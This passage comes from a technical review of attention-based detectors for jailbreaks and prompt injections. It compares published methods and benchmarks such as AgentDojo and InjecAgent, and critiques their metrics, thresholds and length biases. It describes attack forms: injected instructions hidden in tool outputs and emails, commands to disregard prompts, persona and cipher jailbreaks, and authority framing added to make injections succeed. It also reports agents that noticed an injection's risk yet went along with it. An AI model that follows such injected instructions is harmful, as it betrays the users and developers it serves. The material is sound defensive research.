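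PADD's F1 scores of 91% to 97.5% overstate how well it detects attacks, because Bao and colleagues treat benign prompts as the positive class and count failed attacks as benign. A detector that never flagged a prompt would score about 92% on the DeepSeek model, slightly more than PADD's 91%. On the other three models it would score 78% to 90%, while PADD scores 96% to 97.5%.

### Does safety tuning weaken the signal?

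Siska and Sankaran attribute the low F1 of Phi-3.5-mini to its safety tuning and conclude that fine-tuned models may be poor sources of internal features. Phi-2, a pre-trained model without such tuning, gave a stronger attention signal, although it declined only 8% of the jailbreaks and answered the rest with harmful or nonsensical text. Phi-3.5-mini declined 41%.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of safety tuning, because the two models also differ in size and generation. Microsoft has released only the tuned version of Phi-3.5-mini, so nobody outside the company can compare it with its base version. The precision requirement may also exaggerate the gap. It allows only a few false alarms, so a handful of benign questions with unusually high scores would force the threshold up and sharply lower the recall, even if the detector ranked nearly all other prompts correctly. An AUROC for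 each model would help settle this, but Siska and Sankaran report none.

Weng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using 18 pairs of base and tuned models. Tuning didn't systematically change how well probes detected harm from the outputs of attention heads, though the probes didn't use attention weights. Later detectors that used attention weights from every layer of tuned models also worked well. Phi-3.5-mini's poor result may therefore come from something particular to that model, or from using only the last layer.

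### One classifier for many system prompts

Each of the 640 features corresponds to a particular token of the safety instruction. Adding one token to the instruction adds 32 features and moves others to new positions, so the old classifier no longer fits. Siska and Sankaran acknowledge that any change to the system prompt requires regenerating the training data. This takes little computation (one generated token for each of 5,900 prompts), but the developer also has to choose a new threshold and repeat the tests, since performance varied with the wording. If the small model had its own permanent instruction, changes to the main chatbot's system prompt would not require this work.

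*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses features that don't depend on the length of the system prompt. For every head in every layer, it averages the attention from all tokens of the user's prompt to all tokens of the system prompt. This gives one number per head, or 1,024 for Llama 3.1 8B, and a small neural network classifies them. A second version processes each pair of tokens with part of the network before averaging, so it can detect a conflict between a few words that the plain average would hide.

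Their benign set is also better suited to the question. It includes harmless prompts without relevant instructions and prompts whose instructions agree with the system prompt. For example, if a system prompt requires short answers, one user might ask for a short answer and another for a long essay. Both prompts contain an instruction about length, so a detector can't separate them just by detecting an instruction.

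On Qwen3-8B, both versions wrongly flagged at most 1% of benign prompts and missed at most 1% of conflicting ones in each of eight application areas. However, these prompts are very different from ordinary jailbreaks. GPT-4o generated them all, and asking for a long answer against the developer's wishes is not harmful. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier for attacks, missed at least 95% of them.

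Jia and colleagues also tested the detectors on IHEval, a benchmark made by other researchers. On its rule-following prompts, the second version missed 4% to 10% of conflicts and wrongly flagged up to 6% of benign prompts, depending on the model. With Qwen3-8B, it missed 4% and wrongly flagged 3%. At those rates, if one prompt in 1,000 contained a conflict, only about 3% of flagged prompts would contain one.

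### Predicting which injections will work

Other trained detectors look for prompt injections in documents or web pages, and measure how attention divides between the trusted instruction and this outside text. For each head, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, compute

ρ = attention on the instruction / (attention on the instruction + attention on the outside text)

at the last token before the response. If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the instruction and 0.10 on the outside text, ρ is 0.75.

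BASIS trains two logistic regressions on these ratios. One predicts whether the text contains an injection, and had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. The other predicts whether the model will follow the injection, and is trained only on attacks, with the model's responses as labels. BASIS blocks a prompt only if both predictions are positive, so the model can still complete its task when it would have ignored the injection.

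The predictions depend on mostly different heads. For Qwen3-8B, the first classifier typically used about 10 heads and the second 100 to 300. Qin and colleagues tested them on a task of classifying the sentiment of texts, with six developer instructions and 500 attacks on each. Qwen3-8B resisted every attack under the two strongest instructions. The results for the other four were:

| Instruction | Attacks that work | Of these, blocked | Attacks the model resists | Of these, blocked |
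|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 178 | 170 (96%) | 322 | 40 (12%) |
| L1 | 265 | 246 (93%) | 235 | 21 (9%) |
| L2 | 43 | 34 (79%) | 457 | 42 (9%) |
| L3 | 50 | 44 (88%) | 450 | 28 (6%) |

For L2, Qin and colleagues report that 1.8% of attacks (nine of 500) still succeed. Without the defence, 43 would have succeeded, so it fails to stop 21% of the attacks that would otherwise work.

Even so, BASIS predicts outcomes far better than the classifiers for prose and poetry did. One reason may be that it keeps the attention heads separate. Its task may also be easier, because the attacks follow several known templates and the classifier could learn which of them usually work on a given model.

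*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies each token of the outside text by the attention it receives from the first 32 response tokens, so that it can delete the injected words and keep the rest. The detector was right on 97.9% to 99.6% of test cases across five models, but it can't act until the model has begun to respond.

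### Transfer to new data

A trained classifier can fail when the deployed prompts differ from its training data. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this with a linear classifier on the same ratios. It gives each head the weight

w = (mean ρ on attacks − mean ρ on benign inputs) / (variance on attacks + variance on benign inputs)

apart from a small correction for stability. A head therefore counts for more if its ratio differs clearly between the two classes and varies little within them.

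On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use tools such as banking and messaging services, the classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.94 over five models when trained on other AgentDojo cases, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on any of the other three benchmarks. In Qwen2 1.5B, the weights learned on AgentDojo had almost nothing in common with those learned elsewhere. Attacks in AgentDojo shifted attention towards the user's instruction in about 42% of the heads, whereas on two of the other benchmarks nearly every head shifted away from it. Kawasaki and Lee used only 51 AgentDojo cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

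More flexible classifiers transferred even worse. When Kawasaki and Lee let the classifier for Qwen2 1.5B use correlations between heads in the same layer, its AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.98 on AgentDojo but fell from 0.86 to 0.31 and from 0.84 to 0.26 on two other benchmarks, where it mostly ranked benign inputs above attacks. AttentionDefense's random forest, with 640 features, can also learn from combinations of features, so a varied test set is especially important for it.

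*Are You Reading the Right Thing* (2026) points out that all these detectors also need attention weights that fast implementations of transformers don't return. Kawasaki and Lee had to store the full table of weights for every head, which raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens. They suggest computing only the last token's row, the only one their detector uses, but haven't implemented this.

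## Scores with a threshold: attention entropy and attention to the instruction

A trained classifier can fit its training prompts too closely, as the AgentDojo results showed. A simpler detector reduces the attention weights to one number and flags the prompt when that number crosses a threshold. It has much less to learn, but the number has to be comparable between short questions and long documents. Pu and colleagues proposed using attention entropy as the score for detecting jailbreaks. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) proposed using attention to the original instruction to detect prompt injections. Other researchers have since tested both signals on harder data.

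### Two entropies in one score

Pu and colleagues call their detector Attention-Based Defense (ABD). It gives a prompt x the risk score

R(x) = E(x) + β × C(x)

where E is the attention entropy averaged over generation steps, layers and heads, C is what they call the conditional entropy of the prompt, and β sets the weight of C. A high score counts as risky because widely spread attention may leave little for the sensitive words. If the score exceeds a threshold, ABD doesn't block the prompt. It adds a warning that tells the model to look for harmful parts first and then answer safely.

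Conditional entropy normally measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, given the tokens before it. If a model gives "To" and "Use" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If it is certain of "To", the entropy is 0. Pu and colleagues start from this definition but then substitute attention weights for the probabilities:

C(x) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i, j) ln a(i, j)

Here a(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j. The stated justification for the substitution is that attention weights, like probabilities, are never negative and add up to 1, but any set of shares has these properties. Attention weights divide attention among the tokens already in the prompt, while next-token probabilities cover every token the model could write next. In the "Kill process 4127 now" example, a head could put all its attention on "Kill", for an entropy of 0, while the next-token probability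 was still spread across ten ways to begin the response.

C is therefore a second attention entropy, and the risk score adds two measures of the same property. The formula for C has no index for layers or heads, so it doesn't specify which heads' weights to use.

### How the score grows with length

E is an average, but C is a sum over every token in the prompt. If attention is uniform, the first token attends only to itself, the second divides its attention between two tokens, and token i divides its attention among i tokens, for an entropy of ln i. The sum is

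C = ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln n = ln(n!)

| | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the last token, ln n | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Sum over all tokens, ln(n!) | 42 | 863 |

When attention is uniform in both prompts, a prompt ten times as long has a C about 20 times as high. Real heads concentrate their attention more than this, but longer prompts still score higher. For example, a 33-token prompt with half the maximum entropy at every token scores as high as a 20-token prompt with the maximum.

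Adding text to the end of a prompt can never lower C. Earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so their entropies stay the same, and each new token adds an entropy of at least 0. A user who pastes a contract after a question raises C regardless of the contract's content. Many jailbreaks surround a request with a long scenario, so C could flag them just because they are long.

E might have the opposite problem and fall as the number of tokens grows. Pu and colleagues write that its normalising factor accounts for the number of tokens, steps, layers and heads. If that means dividing by the number of tokens, n, uniform attention at a single step gives ln n / n, which falls from 0.15 for 20 tokens to 0.03 for 200. Dividing each entropy by its maximum, as Bao and colleagues did in PADD, would be a better correction.

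C made little difference to the results. On Llama 2 7B, Pu and colleagues raised β from 0, where C has no effect on the score, to 10, and the success rate of their own attack, ABA, stayed at about 4%. E may already identify the attacks, or ABD may flag nearly every prompt, in which case the weights wouldn't matter. If the threshold stayed the same, raising β would increase the scores of long prompts by thousands and could only add flags.

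### The detector or the warning?

The main test used nine attack methods on a subset of AdvBench, with GPT-4o judging the responses. The table shows average attack success rates:

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 45.0% | 42.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 42.8% | 43.4% | 40.1% |
| Self-Reminder | 3.4% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
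| ABD | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

(The 44.6% includes a success rate of 84.2% for ReNeLLM. Elsewhere the paper gives 64.2% for the same attack and model, which would lower the average to 42.4%.)

ABD has the lowest rate on every model, but Self-Reminder comes close without a detector, by adding to the prompt a reminder to behave responsibly. On Llama 2 7B, Self-Reminder lowers the rate by 41.2 percentage points and ABD lowers it by 42.9. The 1.7-point difference might come from the wording of ABD's warning, which includes an instruction to search the prompt for harmful content, rather than from the entropy score.

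A version of ABD that flagged every prompt could get the same attack success rates. The detector is meant to spare harmless prompts the warning, so its benefit should appear on those prompts. Pu and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate or how often the models refuse harmless requests under ABD. They also don't test ABD's own warning on every prompt, which would separate the effect of the warning from that of the detector.

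ABD treats high attention entropy as suspicious, and ABA favours prompts that have it. ABD cut ABA's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 97.5% to 4.0%, but this is weak evidence of how well ABD would work against an attacker who keeps the entropy low.

### Good blocking with a poor signal

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that raw attention entropy is an unreliable sign of risk, because a harmless prompt may call for broad attention while a short or encoded harmful one may concentrate it. The paper's defence, also called TERM, therefore compares attention entropy during the response with a baseline from the end of the same prompt. When the entropy stays above the baseline, TERM weakens or reverses what one layer adds to the hidden state. An ablation in the paper shows why attack success alone is not enough to judge an entropy-based defence.

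On Llama 3.1 8B, TERM blocked 97.0% of jailbreaks on average, and the model refused 1.4% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests. Without the prompt baseline, TERM still blocked 93.7% of jailbreaks, but the model refused 77.8% of the harmless requests. Testing only on jailbreaks would have missed this increase in refusals. ABD has no such baseline, but its warning is a milder intervention than changing the hidden state.

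### Attention entropy against next-token uncertainty

Dang and colleagues also tested attention entropy as a jailbreak detector, without intervening. For each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), they recorded 1,200 runs of up to 32 generated tokens. Of these, 650 used prompts from seven jailbreak families and 550 used harmless prompts from XSTest and a similar benchmark, OKTest.

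They divide each head's entropy by its maximum:

H′ = H / ln K

where K is the number of tokens the head can attend to, limited to the most recent 128. The running example has an entropy of 1.15 out of a possible 1.61, so H′ is 0.71. They average H′ over all heads in one layer and over the eight most recent positions.

For comparison, they computed two measures of uncertainty about the next token. One is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which ABD's "conditional entropy" would have measured if it had used those probabilities. The other is 1 minus the probability of the most likely token. The remaining signals measure how far attention entropy has moved from the baseline in the prompt.

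They set each alarm threshold on training data so that at most 5% of harmless runs would trigger the alarm at any point in the 32 steps, then tested the threshold on held-out runs. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts flagged at or before each step, averaged with equal weight over the 21 combinations of model and jailbreak family. Step 1 comes before the first response token.

| Signal | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 32 |
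|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 45.5% | 60.9% | 75.1% |
| Accumulated change from baseline, direction learned | 41.8% | 64.9% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Standardised change from baseline | 0.0% | 39.9% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| Size of change, either direction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Next-token entropy | 4.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| 1 − probability of the most likely token | 2.7% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 14.8% |

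Attention entropy flagged 36% of jailbreak prompts before the response began, about seven times as many as next-token entropy did. This supports the idea that attention contains an early signal that next-token entropy doesn't capture. A model may be equally confident in its next token whether it is about to refuse or comply, which would explain why next-token entropy flagged so few.

Accumulating the change from the baseline helped most in the first few steps and made little difference by step 32. On held-out harmless runs, the accumulated signal triggered 4.4% of the time, compared with 5.1% for plain attention entropy, but its false alarms tended to last longer.

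Detection depends heavily on whether a rise or a fall in entropy counts as suspicious. For the accumulated signal in the table, the direction came from training data. When Dang and colleagues instead decided in advance to flag only rises above the baseline, the signal caught almost no jailbreaks. ABD also assumes that higher entropy means higher risk, but it measures absolute entropy rather than a change.

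TERM itself uses the fixed direction. It evidently can block most jailbreaks with a signal that barely works as an alarm, although the settings for the defence and the alarm test differ slightly. As with ABD, a low attack success rate is not evidence of good detection.

### What these alarms detect

This comparison labels a prompt as positive if it comes from a jailbreak dataset, so an alarm counts as correct even if the model would have refused. In Dang and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen2.5 without a defence blocked 88% of GCG prompts and 92% of prompts from a persona jailbreak called AIM, but none of the prompts that used ciphers. A detector could therefore score well on GCG and AIM mostly by flagging prompts the model would have blocked anyway. The results don't show whether attention entropy predicts refusal or a harmful answer.

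Prompt length could also contribute. The harmless prompts are mostly short questions, while several of the jailbreak families use long templates. Dividing by ln K removes the effect of length only when attention is uniform. The head in the earlier length example gives four sensitive words a score of 2 and every other token a score of 0. Its H′ is 0.83 with 12 tokens and 0.96 with 128, although the scores are the same in both cases. A threshold of 0.90 would separate the two prompts by length alone. Testing long harmless prompts would show how much of the 75% comes from length.

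The choice of harmless prompts clearly matters in a second test by Dang and colleagues. They used attention entropy to separate plain harmful requests from harmless text at each layer of ten models. The harmful requests came from three benchmarks, and the harmless text was either school maths problems or ordinary instructions.

Many layers separated the two classes well when the comparison prompts were maths problems, with peak AUROCs close to 1. The AUROC fell close to 0.5 in many layers when they were ordinary instructions, and below 0.5 in some, where the signal ranked the classes in the wrong order. In Llama 3.1 8B, separation declined through the middle layers and recovered in later ones.

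The high AUROCs probably reflect the difference in form between maths problems and requests more than they reflect harm. Dang and colleagues warn against treating absolute attention entropy as a universal sign of harmfulness.

### Attention Tracker's focus score

Attention to the instruction is a more specific signal than entropy because it measures which text loses attention, not just how widely attention spreads. Hung and colleagues apply it to prompt injection. Suppose a developer instructs a model to correct the grammar of a text, and the text contains a hidden instruction to classify it as spam. If the model follows the hidden instruction, some of its heads may shift attention away from the original one, which Hung and colleagues call the distraction effect.

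They first compared several types of injection on Llama 3 8B. Types that succeeded more often drew more attention away from the instruction. Like the comparison of five jailbreak methods, this one doesn't show that attention predicts which attempts succeed within a type.

For each head, they add up the attention weights from the last prompt token to the instruction. The focus score is the average of these sums over a few selected heads:

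focus score = (1/m) × Σ A(h, instruction)

where m is the number of selected heads and A(h, instruction) is head h's total attention to the instruction. A score below the threshold triggers an alarm. The score is available before the first response token and doesn't require running the model a second time.

To select the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences. They paired each with an instruction to say a random word, and made an attack version by appending a simple command to disregard the instruction. They keep a head if

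(μₙ − kσₙ) − (μₐ + kσₐ) > 0

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its attention to the instruction, n stands for normal inputs, a for attacks, and k is 4. Suppose a head's attention averages 0.60 on normal inputs and 0.30 on attacks, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The result is 0.48 − 0.46 = 0.02, so the head qualifies. If the standard deviation on attacks were 0.05, the result would be −0.02 and the head would not, even with the same means.

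This rule keeps very few heads. In Llama 3 8B, k = 4 selects 0.3% of them, or about three out of 1,024:

| Selection in Llama 3 8B | AUROC on deepset data | Approximate number of heads |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.821 | 1,024 |
| k = 2 | 0.906 | 106 |
| k = 3 | 0.985 | 22 |
| k = 4 | 0.986 | 3 |
| k = 5 | 0.869 | 1 |

Averaging over all heads hides much of the signal, as in the earlier studies. The results for k = 3 and k = 4 are almost the same, so the method doesn't depend on one exact setting. But at k = 5 it uses about one head and does much worse.

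### Results on short injections

Hung and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. Open-Prompt-Injection supplied 2,000 inputs built from five language tasks and four types of attack, and the test set from the company deepset has 116 inputs. Ranges in the table cover the five models:

| Detector | AUROC, Open-Prompt-Injection | AUROC, deepset |
|---|---|---|
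| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Prompt Guard, Meta's trained text classifier | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Protect AI's trained text classifier | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Asking the model whether the text is safe | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |
| Known-answer test | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |

The known-answer test prompts the model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the detector classifies the text as containing an injection.

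Attention Tracker performs best on both datasets for every model, and it stays accurate on the smallest model. The trained text classifiers each do well on one dataset and worse on the other. Two of the four attack types in Open-Prompt-Injection use the same kind of command to disregard instructions that Hung and colleagues used to select the heads, which partly explains the advantage on that dataset. The deepset result is better evidence that the heads work on other injections.

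They also tested the effect of length by giving Llama 3 the same instruction with increasingly long texts. The focus score fell much less than the growth in length would suggest, so the selected heads seem to favour the instruction strongly. The test used ordinary text, not the long, structured data that a software agent reads.

### The same score inside agents

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on that kind of data. For example, an agent might request a list of transactions from a banking tool, and one of the descriptions might contain an injected instruction. In these cases, they treated the user's task as the instruction and the tool's output as the data.

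They followed Hung and colleagues' published code rather than the accompanying paper, which describes a simple sum. The code uses the same ratio as BASIS (the instruction's share of the attention on instruction and data). They also fixed an error in the code that misplaced the boundary between instruction and data for some models.

Besides AgentDojo, they used InjecAgent, another benchmark for agents with tools, and LLMail-Inject, which contains attacks on a simulated email assistant. They tested both Attention Tracker and AttnDA, their linear discriminant classifier, which gives each head its own weight as described in the previous section. These are the average AUROCs over the same five models:

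| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic data | Attention Tracker, matching data | AttnDA, synthetic data | AttnDA, matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

"Synthetic data" means the sentences from GPT-4 that Hung and colleagues used. "Matching data" means other examples from the same benchmark, which Kawasaki and Lee used to select the heads or train the classifier.

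The first column reproduces the strong result on deepset, but performance on AgentDojo is close to chance and varies by model, from 0.39 on Qwen2 1.5B to 0.83 on Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3, the focus scores of benign and attacked inputs largely overlap on AgentDojo, while benign inputs score clearly higher on deepset.

On InjecAgent, much of the problem was the choice of heads. Selecting them on matching data instead of the synthetic sentences raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.95. This result is uncertain because InjecAgent has only 16 benign inputs against 992 attacks.

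On AgentDojo, choosing new heads barely helped because Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls during an attack, and in many Qwen2 1.5B heads it rose. Suppose an attack lowers the ratio in head A from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises it in head B from 0.40 to 0.50. Attention Tracker can use only head A, which changes by 0.10. A linear classifier can use both by subtracting A from B, and the difference changes by 0.20, from −0.20 to 0.

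AttnDA's AUROC of 0.94 on AgentDojo has a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.00, so its advantage over Attention Tracker's 0.62 is probably real despite the small test set. But, as the previous section showed, AttnDA needs matching training data to do this well. On the other three benchmarks, Attention Tracker with matching data did slightly better than AttnDA, averaging 0.95 against 0.92.

AttnDA does slightly better than Attention Tracker when the training and test benchmarks differ. Over the 12 possible pairs, it averaged 0.79 to Attention Tracker's 0.75, and it scored higher in nine. Weighting the heads therefore helps somewhat on unfamiliar data, but far less than training on examples from the application.

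### Why a threshold may not carry over

Even where a detector's AUROC holds up, its threshold may not. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank within one dataset. Consider a threshold of 0.60 and these invented focus scores:

| Data | Benign inputs | Attacked inputs | AUROC | Flagged at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.0 | Attacks only |
| Long tool outputs | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.0 | Everything |

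The score separates the classes perfectly in both rows, but the threshold from the first row would stop every task in the second. Differences in text length could easily shift the scores this much. Under uniform attention, a 20-token instruction has a ratio of 0.25 next to a 60-token text and 0.01 next to a 2,000-token tool output. The heads that Attention Tracker selects are much less sensitive to length, but the threshold still fails whenever benign scores drop below it.

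Neither Hung and colleagues nor Kawasaki and Lee report how a threshold set on one dataset performs on another; they give only AUROCs. The AUROC of 0.89 on LLMail-Inject, for example, does not measure how many ordinary emails a threshold chosen on short texts would flag. A developer would need to set the threshold on benign data from their own application, and possibly reset it when a tool began to return longer results.

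Attention Tracker can't separate the two classes on AgentDojo at any threshold because their scores overlap too much.

### From injections to harmful requests

These results show that some heads respond when two pieces of text give competing instructions, at least in fairly short inputs. The injected instruction does not have to be harmful. Open-Prompt-Injection, for example, swaps one ordinary language task for another, such as grammar correction for spam detection. A high AUROC on this benchmark means the detector identifies the swap, whatever the new task is.

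A harmful request from a user may involve no competing instruction. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's car, the request is the instruction and there is no outside data. The ratio in the published code would then be 1, the safest possible score, because all the attention included in the ratio falls on the instruction.

A developer could instead treat the system prompt as the instruction and the user's message as the data, which is close to what Siska and Sankaran did. A jailbreak that tells the model to disregard its rules might then lower the score, much as an injection does, but a harmful request inside a story might not, because it need not challenge the rules. A long, harmless message could also lower the score by drawing attention away from the system prompt. To test whether the focus score detects harm, researchers would have to compare harmful and harmless user messages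 of equal length under the same system prompt, including messages with no attempt to override it.

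## Attention weights compared with other internal signals

Anyone who can record a model's attention weights can also record its head outputs and hidden states. The weights are harder to extract because fast attention implementations don't return them, so a detector should use them only if they contain information the other signals lack.

### Five detectors on the same prompts

*Are You Reading the Right Thing*, by two researchers from the company Operant AI, compares Attention Tracker with four detectors based on hidden states. Every prompt combined a task, such as summarising, with external content, such as a support ticket. For each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the researchers used 2,000 prompts with an injection in the external content and 1,000 benign prompts in the same template.

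An attack counted as successful only if the response materially followed the injected instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna judged each response twice, and a further pass settled unclear cases. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The researchers did not use these labels to fit any of the detectors:

| Detector | Input | Data used to fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention weights at the last prompt token, from 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma | Short synthetic sentences with and without an injection |
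| PIShield | Hidden state at the last prompt token, from one layer | Prompts with and without an injection |
| Exposure probe | Hidden state just before the response, from one layer | Steps of software agents that had or hadn't just read an injection |
| Role Confusion | Hidden states of up to 16 tokens in the external content | The same texts presented as system, user, assistant or tool messages |
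| J-lens | Hidden states translated into words, partly from the response | Prompts with and without an injection |

Role Confusion measures how much the model's internal representation of the external content resembles that of a system prompt. J-lens looks for words such as "injection" and "fraud" among the concepts the model might be about to express.

The table shows AUROCs against the same benign prompts:

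| Detector | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Qwen, all | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks | Gemma, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.636 | 0.707 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 0.980 | 0.935 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.836 | 0.855 | 0.615 | 0.683 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.707 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.770 |
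| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.811 | 0.519 | 0.788 | 0.711 |

Attention Tracker is the best detector of successful attacks on both models but is much weaker on failed ones, while PIShield shows the opposite pattern. The figures for all attacks therefore depend on the share that failed. On Gemma that share was 72%, which favours PIShield.

### Recognising an attack and following it

The researchers distinguish "recognition awareness", whether the model recognizes an injection, from "influence awareness", whether the injection influences its response. A blatant injection may leave a strong trace of something suspicious in the hidden state, and the same recognition may help the model refuse. PIShield and J-lens would then give failed attacks the highest scores. Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the external text just before it responds, which is closer to measuring influence.

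A model can also recognise an attack and still go along with it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing* cites earlier work on 634 Qwen3-8B agent steps in which an exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly noted the risk but still took a non-defensive action.

However, the exposure probe and Role Confusion both read hidden states, and both did better on successful attacks, so the results don't show that attention weights track influence while hidden states track recognition. On Gemma, the exposure probe came within 0.032 of Attention Tracker on those attacks.

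The labels used to fit a detector may matter more than the signal it uses. Qin and colleagues' BASIS has two scores, both computed only from attention weights. *Are You Reading the Right Thing* reports that the score for detecting whether an injection is present had an AUROC of 0.707 for predicting which attacks would work, while the score trained on attack outcomes averaged 0.953. A hidden-state probe trained on outcomes might do as well on the Qwen and Gemma prompts, but the researchers didn't train one.

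The way the researchers built the attack set could also favour some detectors. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 succeeded only after the researchers appended text presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. A detector could score well on these by responding to the added text. But even if Attention Tracker ranked all 234 above every benign prompt, its AUROC on the other 335 would be about 0.81, well above the 0.636 for failed attacks. On Qwen, only 53 of the 800 successful attacks needed the added text, so they can hardly have affected the result.

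Length is harder to rule out because the benign prompts have the same template as the attacks but not necessarily the same length. The researchers acknowledge that length or wording could explain part of the pattern.

PIShield and Attention Tracker seem to miss different attacks, so combining them might catch more than either does alone. Such an improvement would be the clearest sign that attention weights help detection beyond what hidden states provide, but the two detectors were tested only separately. Attention weights may have less to add in newer architectures. Qwen3.6, for example, has full attention in only ten of its 40 layers, whereas every layer produces a hidden state.

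### The same weights with different content

Because head outputs also depend on the value vectors, two prompts with identical weights can still produce different outputs.

Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on "kill" and 0.3 on the word after it. In one prompt that word is "process", and in the other it is "neighbour". "Kill" has the same value vector in both prompts, because a token can't attend to later words. Suppose also that the first entry of each vector measures how strongly it points towards refusal:

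| | Value of "kill" | Value of the next word | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "process" | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3) |
| "neighbour" | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (3, 1) = (1.6, 0.3) |

The attention entropy is 0.61 nats for both prompts, and every other feature computed from these weights is also identical between them. No detector could therefore separate the prompts using this row of weights alone. A probe on the head output could separate them with a threshold of 0.8 on the first entry.

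Weights can also contain information that head outputs lose. If both words had the value vector (1, 0), the output would be (1, 0) whether the weights were 0.7 and 0.3 or the other way round, but the weights would show which word the head attended to more. This could help to detect injections, where it matters whether information comes from the developer's instruction or from an outside document. However, a difference in weights that leaves the head's output unchanged can't affect the model's response through that head.

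### AISA

Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, searched a model for the place where harmful intent is easiest to detect. They used prompts from the safety benchmark AEGIS-2 and trained linear probes at 15 positions in every layer of an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, covering the attention heads, the feed-forward networks and the hidden states between them. At most positions, the probes did at least as well as specialised guard models had done on the benchmark.

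Head outputs gave the highest accuracy of any position when only the best few heads were used, and the lowest when all heads were averaged. Attention Tracker also depends on choosing heads, so specialised heads seem to matter for both attention weights and head outputs.

Song and colleagues also followed the probes' predictions through the prompt, token by token. On harmful prompts, the heads' predictions varied until the last few template tokens and then converged. Benign prompts showed less convergence. AISA therefore reads the heads only at the last token before the response. Each of the chosen heads gets its own risk estimate:

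p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the head output (taken before the output matrix), w and b are learned from labeled prompts, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. AISA ranks the heads by accuracy on validation data and averages the estimates of the best 16:

q = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₆) / 16

If 12 heads give 0.9 and four give 0.5, the risk score q is 0.8. Head outputs in Llama 3.1 8B have 128 entries, so the detector has only 2,064 learned numbers. When AISA is used as a defence, the model responds normally if the score is below 0.4 and must refuse if it is 0.85 or above. Between these thresholds, AISA makes refusal words more likely as the score rises.

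### AISA against dedicated detectors

Song and colleagues trained the probes on about 8,000 prompts from four collections and tested them on 13 datasets. Five of these consist of held-out prompts from the same collections, while the other eight are separate benchmarks. Averaging the published accuracies for each group gives a clearer picture than the overall mean:

| Detector | Five datasets from the training collections | Eight separate benchmarks | All 13 |
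|---|---|---|---|
| AISA on Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| AISA on Llama 2 13B | 89.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.8% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| Jailbreak-Classifier, a fine-tuned text classifier | 89.9% | 83.9% | 86.2% |
| GradSafe, which uses the model's gradients | 68.9% | 92.2% | 83.2% |
| NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, Nvidia's text classifier | 79.3% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

AISA does about as well as GPT-5-mini, which is much more expensive to run. Jailbreak-Classifier was nearly as accurate as AISA on the training collections, but AISA transfers better to new benchmarks. AISA's lead over GradSafe, however, comes almost entirely from the training collections. On the new benchmarks, the Llama 3.1 8B version of AISA is less than one point ahead of GradSafe.

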